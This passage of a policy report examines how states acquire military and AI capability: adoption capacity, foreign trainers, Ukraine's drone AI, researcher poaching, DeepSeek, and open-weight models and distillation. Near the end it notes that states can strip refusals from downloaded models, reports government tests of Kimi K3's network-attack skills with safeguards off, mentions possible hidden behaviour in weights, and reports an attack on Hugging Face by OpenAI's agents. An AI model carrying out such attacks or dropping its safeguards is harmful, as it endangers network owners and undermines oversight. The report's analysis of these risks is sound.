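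The conditions can partly make up for each other. India's Marut, for example, could go into production without its intended engine because a slower fighter was still useful. A missing supplier matters most when the product is useless without that supplier's part, as an EUV machine is without good mirrors.

The rule comes from these cases, so it needs to be tested on others. The rule would be wrong if a country without a large precision-engineering industry hired a few dozen ASML veterans and was soon making EUV machines. There would also be reason to doubt it if a state with ordinary factories, good instructors and free access to parts still could not make simple attack drones after five years. Tajikistan, where Iran opened a factory for its Ababil-2 drone in 2022, may provide a stricter test than Russia because it has much less industry. The test would be whether local staff could keep the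 factory running if the Iranians left.

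## Adoption capacity: turning an acquired technology into military strength

An army supplied by a drone factory that runs without foreign help still has to learn to fight with the drones. Iraq had a large stock of modern weapons in 1990, including attack helicopters, night-vision equipment and surface-to-surface missiles, and many observers expected it to inflict heavy casualties on the American-led coalition. It did far less damage than they expected. Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla (1999), in *Predicting Military Innovation*, a study for the US Army, blame weaknesses in tactics, intelligence, night training and maintenance. Iraq's problem was its adoption capacity, which concerns armed forces, whereas absorptive capacity concerns engineers and factories.

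### Cost and disruption

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much it costs and how much it forces a military to change. He calls these requirements financial intensity and organisational capital. Financial intensity depends mainly on the cost per unit and is lower if the technology also has civilian uses. Organisational capital is a military's capacity to change. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz estimates it from how broadly a military defines its task, how much it spends on experiments, and how long ago it last went through a change of regime or lost a major war.

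Suppose an innovation requires an amount F of money and an amount O of organisational capital, and a state has f and o. The state can adopt it successfully only if

f ≥ F and o ≥ O

Extra money cannot make up for an army that refuses to change. The king of a small kingdom might buy fifty guns and gain little from them because the nobles who lead his cavalry will not wait for the guns to arrive.

Horowitz's four main cases differ on both measures:

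| Innovation | Cost | Organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low |
| Battleship fleets | Medium | Medium |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High |

Expensive innovations tend to favour states that are already powerful. Innovations that require major reorganisation give the first adopters a longer lead, since rivals cannot simply buy the organisational change.

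The aircraft carrier shows how the measures work. The first ship of the newest American class cost about $13 billion without its aircraft, so few states can afford one. Horowitz explains the organisational side in a later article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). A carrier's crew has to run the ship, launch and recover aircraft, and coordinate with the rest of the fleet. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but its leaders had built their careers on battleships and wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships, and they turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed.

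Most states never tried to adopt aircraft carriers. A review of Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* in Strategic Studies Quarterly quotes his finding that most countries much prefer to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. This is a problem for his theory, because a navy without a carrier may have been unable to adopt one or may have had no use for one. In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, Gilli and Gilli make the same objection to his statistics on suicide bombing, which treated every group that did not use the tactic as unable to adopt it. When they added a rough measure of each group's incentive to use it, Horowitz's main variable, the group's age, lost statistical significance in seven of nine versions of the analysis. They also found that he counted any group formed in 1983 as 23 years old, even if it had lasted only a year.

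Gilli and Gilli still accept that organisation generally affects how military innovations spread. A more basic problem, noted in the Yale Review of International Studies, is that organisational capital is hard to observe, so adoption-capacity theory can become circular. Explanations based on absorptive capacity run the same risk. Adoption-capacity theory is safer when used to predict what an army will need in order to use a technology.

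### Ranjit Singh's foreign officers

In March 1822 two veterans of Napoleon's wars, Jean-François Allard and Jean-Baptiste Ventura, reached Lahore, the capital of the Sikh ruler Ranjit Singh. According to the Wallace Collection, a London museum, people there first suspected them of spying for Britain, and it took them until May to establish their credentials. They had to promise to fight for the Sikh Empire even against their own countrymen, to marry locally, and not to eat beef or smoke in public.

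Ventura trained infantry and Allard trained cavalry. They had French manuals translated into Persian and gave their commands in French. Claude Auguste Court, hired in 1827, organised the artillery and helped to cast its guns. According to The Express Tribune's *Forging Ranjit Singh’s Guns*, he brought the gunners up to European standards. Sikh Scholar, a website on Sikh history, reports that more than sixty foreigners served in Ranjit Singh's military.

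Ranjit Singh had European-trained troops before the Napoleonic veterans arrived. He recruited soldiers from the European-style brigades of the Marathas, another Indian power, after the British East India Company defeated them in 1803. He also hired Maratha artillery specialists to cast his guns. By 1809 his army of 24,000 included 1,500 European-trained infantry. The Napoleonic veterans expanded and improved this force, and by 1833 foreign officers controlled a third of the troops in the Punjab.

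A state of this size could afford muskets and bronze guns, so the harder task was organising soldiers to use them. Sikh soldiers had traditionally fought on horseback, and many despised infantry drill. Ranjit Singh won them over by paying them regularly and taking a personal interest in the training.

He died in June 1839, and his three immediate successors were dead by September 1843. The throne then passed to his youngest son, Duleep Singh, who was five. *The Sikh Empire*, on the collector's site SikhCoins.in, describes how the army gained political power through the *panchayats*, committees that the soldiers elected. These committees bargained with the court over pay and could overrule officers. Allard had died in 1839, and Ventura and Court left in 1843, so when war with the British began two years later, the Sikh army fought almost entirely under local commanders.

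The Sikh army crossed the Sutlej river into British territory on 11 December 1845 and fought the British at Ferozeshah ten days later. FIBIS's *Battle of Ferozeshah* puts the British force at 18,000 men and 65 guns, and the Sikh force at 30,000 men and 150 guns. The British took the Sikh camp on the second day, but by then their artillery had run out of ammunition. A second Sikh army of about 30,000 fresh troops arrived under Tej Singh and then withdrew.

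*Battle of Ferozeshah 21st-22nd December 1845* (Dugdale-Pointon, 2000) offers the innocent explanation that Tej Singh mistook departing British cavalry for a move around his flank. But Britain's National Army Museum notes that he and his colleague Lal Singh were later accused of helping the British, and that courtiers who wanted to weaken the army may have encouraged it to invade. Historians still dispute their motives.

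Estimates of British casualties at Ferozeshah range from about 1,800 to 3,300. History Today's *Ferozeshah and the First Anglo-Sikh War* quotes the governor-general, Sir Henry Hardinge, as saying, "One more such victory and we are undone." The British won decisively at Sobraon in February 1846 and annexed the Punjab in 1849 after a second war.

Isaacson and colleagues recommend judging a military innovation by how much fighting power an army gets from its resources, rather than by whether it wins, because politics, economics and the size of the enemy also decide wars. By that standard, the Sikh infantry and artillery had adopted European methods well, despite their defeat. They nearly beat one of the strongest armies in Asia two years after their best-known instructors had left.

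With better politics, the Sikhs might have won the battle of Ferozeshah but still not the war. Roy (2011), in *The Hybrid Military Establishment*, attributes the East India Company's conquests to its combining British methods with Indian soldiers, animals and money. The Company could have used these resources to raise another army after a defeat.

The defeat was still mainly a political failure, though adoption and politics are hard to separate here. Robert Farley argues in 19FortyFive's *Can the U.S. Military Build an Army for a Foreign Country?* that foreign military help works where committed local leaders know what they want from it. Ranjit Singh was such a leader, but the army's obedience depended on him personally. The foreigners he employed to train regiments and gunners could not give him a competent heir or a chain of command that would survive without one.

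### Western pilots and the Chinese air force

China has recently imported operating skill from countries that regard it as a likely opponent. In October 2022 Britain's Ministry of Defence said up to 30 former British military pilots had gone to train Chinese forces. Recruiters had reportedly offered them about £240,000 a year. British officials believed China wanted to learn how Western pilots fight. They said the pilots did not appear to have broken any existing law.

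American prosecutors have made more specific allegations against Daniel Duggan, a former US Marine Corps pilot who became an Australian citizen. In an indictment, they accuse him of training Chinese military pilots in South Africa between about 2010 and 2012, including in aircraft carrier take-offs and landings, without the licence that American law requires for a defence service. Duggan denies the charges and says he taught civilians. Australian police arrested him in October 2022, and the attorney-general approved his extradition in December 2024, which Duggan then challenged in court. In February 2026 American prosecutors also charged Gerald Brown, a former US Air Force pilot, with training Chinese military pilots without permission.

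The recruitment itself is well established. The Test Flying Academy of South Africa, which employed some of the pilots, has acknowledged training Chinese clients but says it used no classified material. As of early 2026, no Western pilot was publicly known to have been convicted for providing this training.

Governments have responded mostly by restricting future work:

- Britain said that its National Security Act of 2023 would make it easier to prosecute former personnel who pass on sensitive knowledge.
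- The United States restricted exports to the South African academy in June 2023.
- Australia passed a law in 2024 that requires many former defence staff to get permission before working for a foreign military, with prison terms of up to 20 years for the most serious breaches.
- The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning in June 2024 that China was still recruiting.

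Australia's approach is the most practical because officials do not have to prove that a pilot revealed a secret. Much of what these pilots know is tacit and may never have appeared in a classified document.

It is hard to say how much the pilots helped. China made its first carrier landing in November 2012, so the training alleged against Duggan would have come at a useful time. But he flew Harriers, which can land vertically, and probably had limited experience of the cable-arrested landings China was practising. A pilot also cannot teach the rest of a carrier's crew to do their jobs. In his 2018 article, Horowitz judged that China was only beginning to become competent at carrier operations after two decades of work. A few dozen instructors may have shortened this process. They could also have told China how Western pilots would react in a fight, which is useful even to an air force that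 does not copy their tactics.

### What military AI demands

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* compares AI with electricity or the combustion engine because AI has many different military uses. Running a trained model needs much less computing power than training one, so a state without a frontier laboratory can often afford to use AI. The organisational demands vary far more from one use to another. The table below gives this report's own ratings of some current uses on both of Horowitz's measures.

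| Use | Cost | What the force needs besides software |
|---|---|---|
| Translating and summarising documents | Low | A secure network and staff who check the results |
| Finding vehicles in drone video | Low to medium | Labelled images from the area, testing, and analysts |
| Guiding a drone over its last few hundred metres | Low per drone | Combat footage, field tests, and crews who report failures |
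| Managing a battle across several services | High | Shared data, officers trained in the system, and new rules on who may decide |

Translation and summarising are the only uses that need little more than bought software. Software that finds vehicles in video needs more preparation, but Horowitz thought it fairly easy to adopt because it does not threaten any high-status job. He expected battle management to require new specialist careers, with promotion for officers who understand both the software and military operations.

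The American experience supports his view. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, found that US forces still use AI mostly for narrow tasks, helping people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These systems greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes in Iran, but they did not bring strategic success or change how the United States fights. Drones still needed a lot of help from their pilots. The think tank blames military culture, slow bureaucracy and a weakened industrial base. A country can therefore lead the world in making AI models and still be slow to adopt them.

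### Ukraine's use of AI

Ukraine produces no frontier model, but its forces use AI widely. OCHI, a Ukrainian system, collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Reuters reported in December 2024 that it had gathered two million hours of footage, which developers could use to train AI models. Some Ukrainian drones can lock onto a target and steer themselves over the final stretch, where jamming often cuts the pilot's radio link. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that this could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Results probably vary widely with the weather, the target and the crew's skill.

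In 2024 Ukraine also created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones and other uncrewed systems, which gave specialists their own commanders. Drone units earn points for hits they can prove on video, and can exchange the points for equipment. Crews often deal directly with manufacturers, who can then change the software within weeks of a fault at the front.

Foreign specialists helped Ukraine mainly by supplying finished tools. The American company Palantir provided software that combines satellite images, drone video and other reports to find targets. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said in 2023 that Palantir was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, though he had a commercial interest in saying so. In 2025 another company, Auterion, agreed to supply 33,000 AI guidance kits for drones under a Pentagon contract. But Ukrainian volunteers and soldiers developed Delta, the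 country's main digital battlefield map, with some NATO support. Ukrainians also collected the combat data, tested the drones and reorganised the units.

Ukraine depended much less on foreign experts than Ranjit Singh's army did in the 1820s. It already had more than 200,000 information technology workers, many of whom had worked for Western clients. The invasion also gave it a strong reason to change quickly. The Carnegie Endowment found that the barriers to adopting AI are significant in peacetime and even in a limited war, so a state that buys the same software without facing an invasion will probably get less from it.

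Gilli and Gilli concluded in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that fears about the spread of drones were greatly exaggerated, because industrial, organisational and infrastructural constraints would hold most states back. Cheap drones have since eased the industrial constraint, as the Shahed did for Russia. But an army still has to train thousands of crews, protect their radio links and decide who may order a strike.

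## What AI researchers take with them when they move

An army can use AI that others have built, but a state that wants its own frontier model needs people who can train one. Most of those people work for a few companies, which compete hard for them. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) compared this with the 2024 median pay of chief executives at large American companies, $17.1 million, and asked what AI researchers know that could be worth so much.

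### What a researcher can use in a new job

| Knowledge | Examples | Can a departing researcher use it elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Papers, released code, open-weight models | Yes, lawfully, but so can everyone else |
| Written but secret: code and data | Training software, recipes for filtering and mixing data | Not lawfully by taking files; skill and memory allow only a partial rebuilding, which may also be unlawful |
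| Written but secret: failed experiments | Records of methods that did not work | Researchers remember the main lessons; using them may be unlawful, but this is hard to prove |
| Tacit | Research judgement, running very large training jobs | Yes, by skill and lawfully, if the new employer has enough chips and capable colleagues |

Published papers usually describe a method that worked and seldom mention those that failed. American trade secret law can protect knowledge of these failures as well as of successful methods. However, it lets former employees use their general skill and experience, which a court may struggle to distinguish from trade secrets.

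In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer whom it accused of copying confidential files before he accepted a job at OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI too. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because xAI had said little about what OpenAI itself had done, but allowed xAI to amend it.

Engineers learn to run very large training jobs mostly through practice. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Staff have to work out whether the problem is a broken chip, the software or the data, and whether to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. Manuals help, but engineers learn much of this by being on duty when something goes wrong.

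Research judgement is harder to observe. Laboratories test ideas on small models because large ones cost too much, so researchers have to guess which improvements will still work in a model a thousand times bigger. They are free to take this judgement to a new employer, but they can't do much with it if that employer has no large model to train.

### Three organisations that started late

Mistral, xAI and Meta's new laboratory all hired people from the leading producers. Meta had already been releasing its own Llama models since 2023, but it largely started again after Llama 4 was poorly received in April 2025.

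| | Mistral | xAI | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | April 2023 | 2023 | June 2025 |
| Sources of early staff | DeepMind and Meta | DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and others | OpenAI, Google, Apple, Scale AI and Meta itself |
| Reported money | €105 million in 2023, €1.7 billion in 2025 | $12 billion raised in 2024 | $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI; $72 billion of capital spending by all of Meta in 2025 |
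| Reported chips | 3,000 for its Large 3 model of 2025 | 100,000 in 2024, about 200,000 in 2025 | Over 1.3 million planned across Meta by the end of 2025 |

Arthur Mensch left DeepMind to found Mistral in Paris with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had helped build Meta's first Llama model. About five months later they released a small model that beat a Llama 2 model almost twice its size on the tests Mistral reported. So a few people who had built language models before could quickly build another, at least a small one.

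Mistral has not caught up with the leaders since then. The index that Woodward and Rogoyski used had only American and Chinese models in its top fifty. In *The Moonshot*, an essay on whether allied states could build a frontier laboratory, Leicht (2026) calls Mistral a fast follower, a developer that aims to stay a steady distance behind the frontier instead of reaching it.

xAI began in the same year with a similar kind of staff. Its twelve founders included researchers from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI, but it had far more money and built its first cluster of 100,000 chips in 122 days. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, its Grok 4.5 scored 54 in August 2026, when the leading model scored 61. By February 2026 half of the founders had left. Their departure did not stop xAI from producing competitive models, which suggests that they had passed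 on much of what they knew, or that later recruits had brought the same knowledge.

Leicht reports that xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic, which pays $1.25 billion a month for one cluster. He thinks xAI sees no business case for being second-best.

### Meta's recruits and the Muse models

In June 2025, according to Fortune (2026), Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta's AI work. The same month, Meta hired the researchers Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren from OpenAI (Gurman and Wagner, 2025). Zhao became chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence laboratory.

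Fortune (2025) relayed reports that Meta offered leading researchers up to $300 million over four years, partly in shares. The figures may be exaggerated. Nolan (2025), in *Meta's $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff*, attributes the claim of $100 million signing bonuses to Altman, who was trying to keep his staff and had reason to make Meta look desperate. A Meta spokesman called the $300 million reports false, but OpenAI began to raise its own pay (*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*).

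Meta released its first Muse Spark model in April 2026, about ten months after the recruitment drive began. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Meta's Muse Spark Scores 154 on Epoch AI's Index* puts it four points behind the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the index, calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The gap in months was therefore roughly

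12 × (158 − 154) / 14 ≈ 3.4

Later versions of Muse Spark improved quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) gives the April model 43 points, the July model 51 and the August model 54, the same as Grok 4.5. Meta released version 1.3 on 2 September. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) places the public variant level with xAI's newer Grok 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It places a stronger variant, available only to Meta's partners, behind just two models, both from Anthropic. OpenAI began releasing its next model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

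Meta attributes much of the first model's improvement to better methods. It says it spent nine months rebuilding its system for pre-training and could then reach the same capability as Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. To measure this, Meta fitted a scaling law, a formula for how performance improves with compute, to a series of small models. A simple version of such a law is

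error = a × C^(−b)

where C is the training compute, b says how fast the error falls as compute grows, and a depends on the quality of the method. Early research on language models found a b of about 0.05. With that value, a method that lowers a by only 11 per cent reaches the same error with a tenth of the compute, because 0.89^(1/0.05) is about 0.1. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars on chips might therefore sensibly pay a researcher a fortune for a small improvement in method.

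The figure comes from Meta itself, though, and Llama 4 may have been an easy model to beat. Meta's existing staff could also have adopted useful methods that other laboratories, including DeepSeek in China, had published in the meantime.

### Why nobody can isolate the effect of hiring

Hiring, money and compute tend to go together, because the best researchers prefer employers with plenty of chips, and companies that can afford the chips can also afford the researchers. Fifty hires at the reported maximum pay would have cost Meta about $3.75 billion a year, or around 5 per cent of its capital spending in 2025. Meta also reorganised its staff while its supply of chips kept growing.

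Mistral seems to have been short of chips, while Meta seems to have been short of expertise. Mistral and xAI started in the same year with similarly experienced founders, and xAI, which had many more chips, got much closer to the frontier. Meta already had plenty of chips when Llama 4 disappointed, and it did much better after it changed its staff and methods. Both comparisons are rough, because Mistral could not match American pay for its later recruits and Meta had an extra year of published research to draw on.

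### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates is a better test of what a state can achieve than the companies Mistral, xAI and Meta, because its government recruited researchers from abroad for two institutions in Abu Dhabi. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) makes the Falcon models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) was founded in 2019, and its president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States.

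TII developed its early Falcon models with engineers from LightOn, a small French company. Falcon 40B, released in May 2023, briefly led a popular ranking of open-weight models. In September came Falcon 180B, with 180 billion weights trained on 3.5 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). A standard estimate of training compute is six calculations per weight per token:

6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ calculations

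Outside estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, released six months earlier, are about five times as high. A host state with almost no AI industry had therefore come fairly close to the frontier in scale, though not in quality. Several of the French engineers then left to found their own company in Paris.

TII has kept releasing models without them, but much smaller ones. The largest in its 2025 Falcon-H1 series had 34 billion weights. These models combined two kinds of network, so TII's staff were making their own design choices. MBZUAI built a reasoning model on top of a Chinese open-weight model in September 2025, and in December released a model with 70 billion weights that it had trained from scratch.

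Reliable figures for the foreign share of research staff at the two institutions are scarce. About nine in ten residents of the Emirates are foreigners, and the Atlantic Council's *The new playbook for AI leadership* names continued reliance on expatriate talent as a weakness of the country's AI policy. Emiratis have also held senior posts; Ebtesam Almazrouei, for example, directed the early Falcon work.

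On the four-level scale, the Emirates had one working system by 2023 and have since produced several more. Whether local staff did this depends on what "local" means. Organisations based in Abu Dhabi can clearly train models year after year, but there is little evidence that Emirati nationals could do it alone. The newer models show some independent design. The Emirates have not kept pace with the leading producers, and were further from the frontier in late 2026 than in 2023, despite large investments in data centres.

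The United Arab Emirates offers many skilled foreigners ten-year residence visas but seldom citizenship, which the United States gave to many of von Braun's engineers. These workers may therefore be less attached to the country in a crisis. According to the Atlantic Council, Iran threatened the Emirates' AI infrastructure during the conflict that began in February 2026.

### DeepSeek's staff

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, got close to the frontier without a visible recruitment drive at foreign laboratories. After its V3 and R1 models surprised American investors in January 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the people who had signed its papers. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) reports that 111 of the 201 authors with known careers had studied or worked only in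 China. Another 49 had some link to an American institution, and 31 of those had spent just one year in the United States.

Their update, Hoover Institution (2026), covers seven DeepSeek papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known careers, 145 (53.5 per cent) had never left Chinese institutions, but this was true of only ten of the 31 people who signed all seven papers. The 80 authors with American links were also the most cited in the study. Foreign experience may therefore have mattered more among DeepSeek's central researchers than the overall figure suggests.

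The data could understate or overstate the share of purely Chinese careers. It comes from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research that can merge people with the same name. The 2025 study gives DeepSeek's authors an average of 61 publications each, which is a lot for a company known for hiring recent graduates. It also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although he is known for studying at Zhejiang University and running a hedge fund in Hangzhou. Mix-ups like this add foreign careers that never happened, so the true share of purely Chinese careers may be higher. On the other hand, the author lists include people who labelled data or handled business matters, and only 148 of the 197 people listed on the V3 paper were in research and engineering.

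Even if every American link is real, a year at an American university is very different from a job at a frontier laboratory. DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that a state can approach the frontier without hiring the leading producers' staff, but not that most states could do the same. DeepSeek could choose from the graduates of some of the world's strongest technical universities, and Liang's hedge fund had reportedly bought about 10,000 advanced chips before the American export controls of 2022. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $6 million, but Zegart and Johnston cite expert estimates that the real cost of DeepSeek's compute was close to $500 million.

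Its absorptive capacity was high, so it could learn a great deal from published research. It was still behind. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. In March 2026 Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) recorded a rating of 1,424 for DeepSeek and 1,503 for Anthropic on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the higher-rated model with a probability of

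1 / (1 + 10^(−79/400)) ≈ 0.61

### Will hiring still work?

Leicht calls hiring laboratory staff a partly legal form of industrial espionage and expects it to become less and less effective. He argues that laboratories increasingly divide up their secrets, so each employee knows less, and that AI systems now do much of the work. He offers no evidence that laboratories are dividing up their secrets, and they have little reason to describe how they guard them.

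Dividing up secrets would certainly make poaching dearer. Suppose a laboratory splits its method among ten equally large teams, and each member knows only one part. A recruiter who could choose freely would need ten people. If the people who accept offers come from random teams, the recruiter would need about 29 on average to cover all ten, because later recruits often duplicate what earlier ones know. The calculation is

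10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29.3

A rich company or state could still afford 29 people. The division would also hurt the laboratory, because researchers who can't see each other's results make worse decisions, as the Soviet Union's isolated German engineers did.

Leicht's point about AI has more evidence behind it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports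 that Anthropic has more than 30,000 AI agents at work at any one time. These agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with limited supervision.

All these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic sells the product they describe. They also measure activity better than progress. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as without AI, which the company thought was too high. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because people find it hard to estimate such effects. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

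Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reached a higher estimate from Anthropic's report that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as before. All his models imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. The result depends heavily on how much of the job coding used to be. If coding took up a share p of the work and is now s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

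1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With s = 8, the work speeds up by a factor of 1.8 if coding was half of it and 2.1 if coding was 60 per cent. A laboratory's overall progress may speed up by less, because researchers also have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

Agents are weaker at the judgement that makes senior researchers valuable. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made an unhelpful choice, and had its models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64 per cent of cases. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 per cent of the time.

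For now, AI agents are therefore a better substitute for hired programmers than for hired research leaders. A host state might need fewer foreigners but want the most experienced ones even more. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly. During a year's leave between jobs, of the kind Google DeepMind reportedly pays for, a researcher misses about 14 points of progress on Epoch AI's index, which puts GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 only about eight points apart.

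Meta's success does not show whether hiring researchers is becoming a less effective way to acquire expertise, because its best-known recruits moved in mid-2025, before agents did much of the research. A researcher who leaves in late 2026 may know fewer of the details, since agents now write most of the code and run many of the experiments. The agents' instructions and records are also written down, so knowledge that would once have stayed in researchers' heads may end up in secret files that nobody can lawfully take.

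A researcher who leaves a frontier laboratory also loses access to its AI agents. The researcher may be used to working with models that the public can't yet buy, and would work more slowly in a country that had only weaker ones. Leicht reports that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for building rival frontier models. A host state hoping to replace foreign researchers with agents would therefore depend on the same laboratories that employ the researchers.

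## Open models, distillation and bought access as substitutes for recruitment

A state that cannot hire a laboratory's researchers may still be able to use the model they built. Anyone who has a trained model's weights can copy the file within hours at almost no cost, and the copy works as well as the original. Older weapons were harder to copy. A second cannon took as much bronze as the first, and the Soviet Union needed hundreds of factories to copy the B-29.

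But a state does not learn to train a model by running a copy of one, just as an army does not learn to make rifles by buying them. Even a state that runs ten thousand copies of a foreign model has reached at most the level of one working system on the four-level scale.

A state can download an open-weight model, train its own model on the outputs of a better one (distillation), or pay to use a model that stays on its owner's computers.

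| Route | Capability gained | Local skill needed | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Some months behind the best closed models | Engineers who can run and adapt a model | Nobody, once the state has the file; the developer can keep the next model closed |
| Distillation | Part of the better model's ability | A team that can already train models | The better model's owner, unless its weights are open |
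| Bought access | The best models on sale | Ordinary software developers | The owner or its government, within hours |

### Running somebody else's model

A state can run a downloaded model on a network with no internet connection, so it can process secret documents without sending them abroad. It can also train the model further on its own language or military records and remove the model's refusals. Free software and published guides cover much of this work, so engineers who can do it are far easier to find than people who have trained a frontier model.

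Hardware is the main expense. The memory needed is roughly

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

Kimi K2, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion weights, which fill 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of fast memory and costs a few hundred thousand dollars, so one server can hold the model and serve a modest number of users. Retraining every weight by a common method takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 16,000 gigabytes, which would require at least 15 such servers. Methods that need less memory adjust only a small set of added weights. A large ministry would need many servers, but they would still cost far less than building a frontier model.

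Moonshot released a much stronger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the company later published the weights under a custom licence that lets others run the model on their own computers. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested its hacking skills within a week. Their results are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

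| Test | Kimi K3 | Best American models | GLM-5.2 (the previous best open model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at exploiting 41 known flaws in Chrome's software | 32% | 76% | 24% |
| Flaws through which the model could run any code it liked | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |

The simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, and the institutes concluded from this that it could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if given access to their networks. But the simulated company had no defenders, and K3's overall cyber rating came from a single benchmark.

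The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For a state that wants to attack networks, the gap in usable capability is therefore smaller than the table suggests. Open-weight models also help defenders. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used them to fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents that July.

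UK AISI estimated in mid-2026 that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber tasks, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, also stresses that the gap has shrunk. He co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the estimate is the institute's. That estimate is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months for Chinese models on general tests. Outsiders may now find the gap harder to follow because the American centre has since stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

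UK AISI warned that open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". That irreversibility also makes them attractive to a host state, because a developer such as Moonshot cannot take back weights that the state has copied. But the developer can keep its next model closed, as Meta did with Muse Spark after publishing the weights of its Llama models. A state that relied on such a company would then fall further behind each month and would have no staff who could train a successor.

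Politics also affects who publishes models and for whom. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the day after K3's release, President Xi Jinping promised AI cooperation in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new Chinese-led organisation. The Soviet Union granted arms licences for similar reasons. An AI model may carry its maker's political censorship, and nobody can yet inspect a trillion weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour. A careful army would test a downloaded model for months before using it for anything important.

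### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer asks a capable model (the teacher) many questions and trains its own model (the student) to give similar answers. Imitating good answers, which often include written-out reasoning, is much easier than finding them by trial and error.

DeepSeek measured the benefit of distillation in the January 2025 paper that introduced its R1 model. It trained one copy of an open-weight model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and another by trial and error without those examples. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the first copy got about 73 per cent right, the second 47 per cent and R1 itself 80 per cent.

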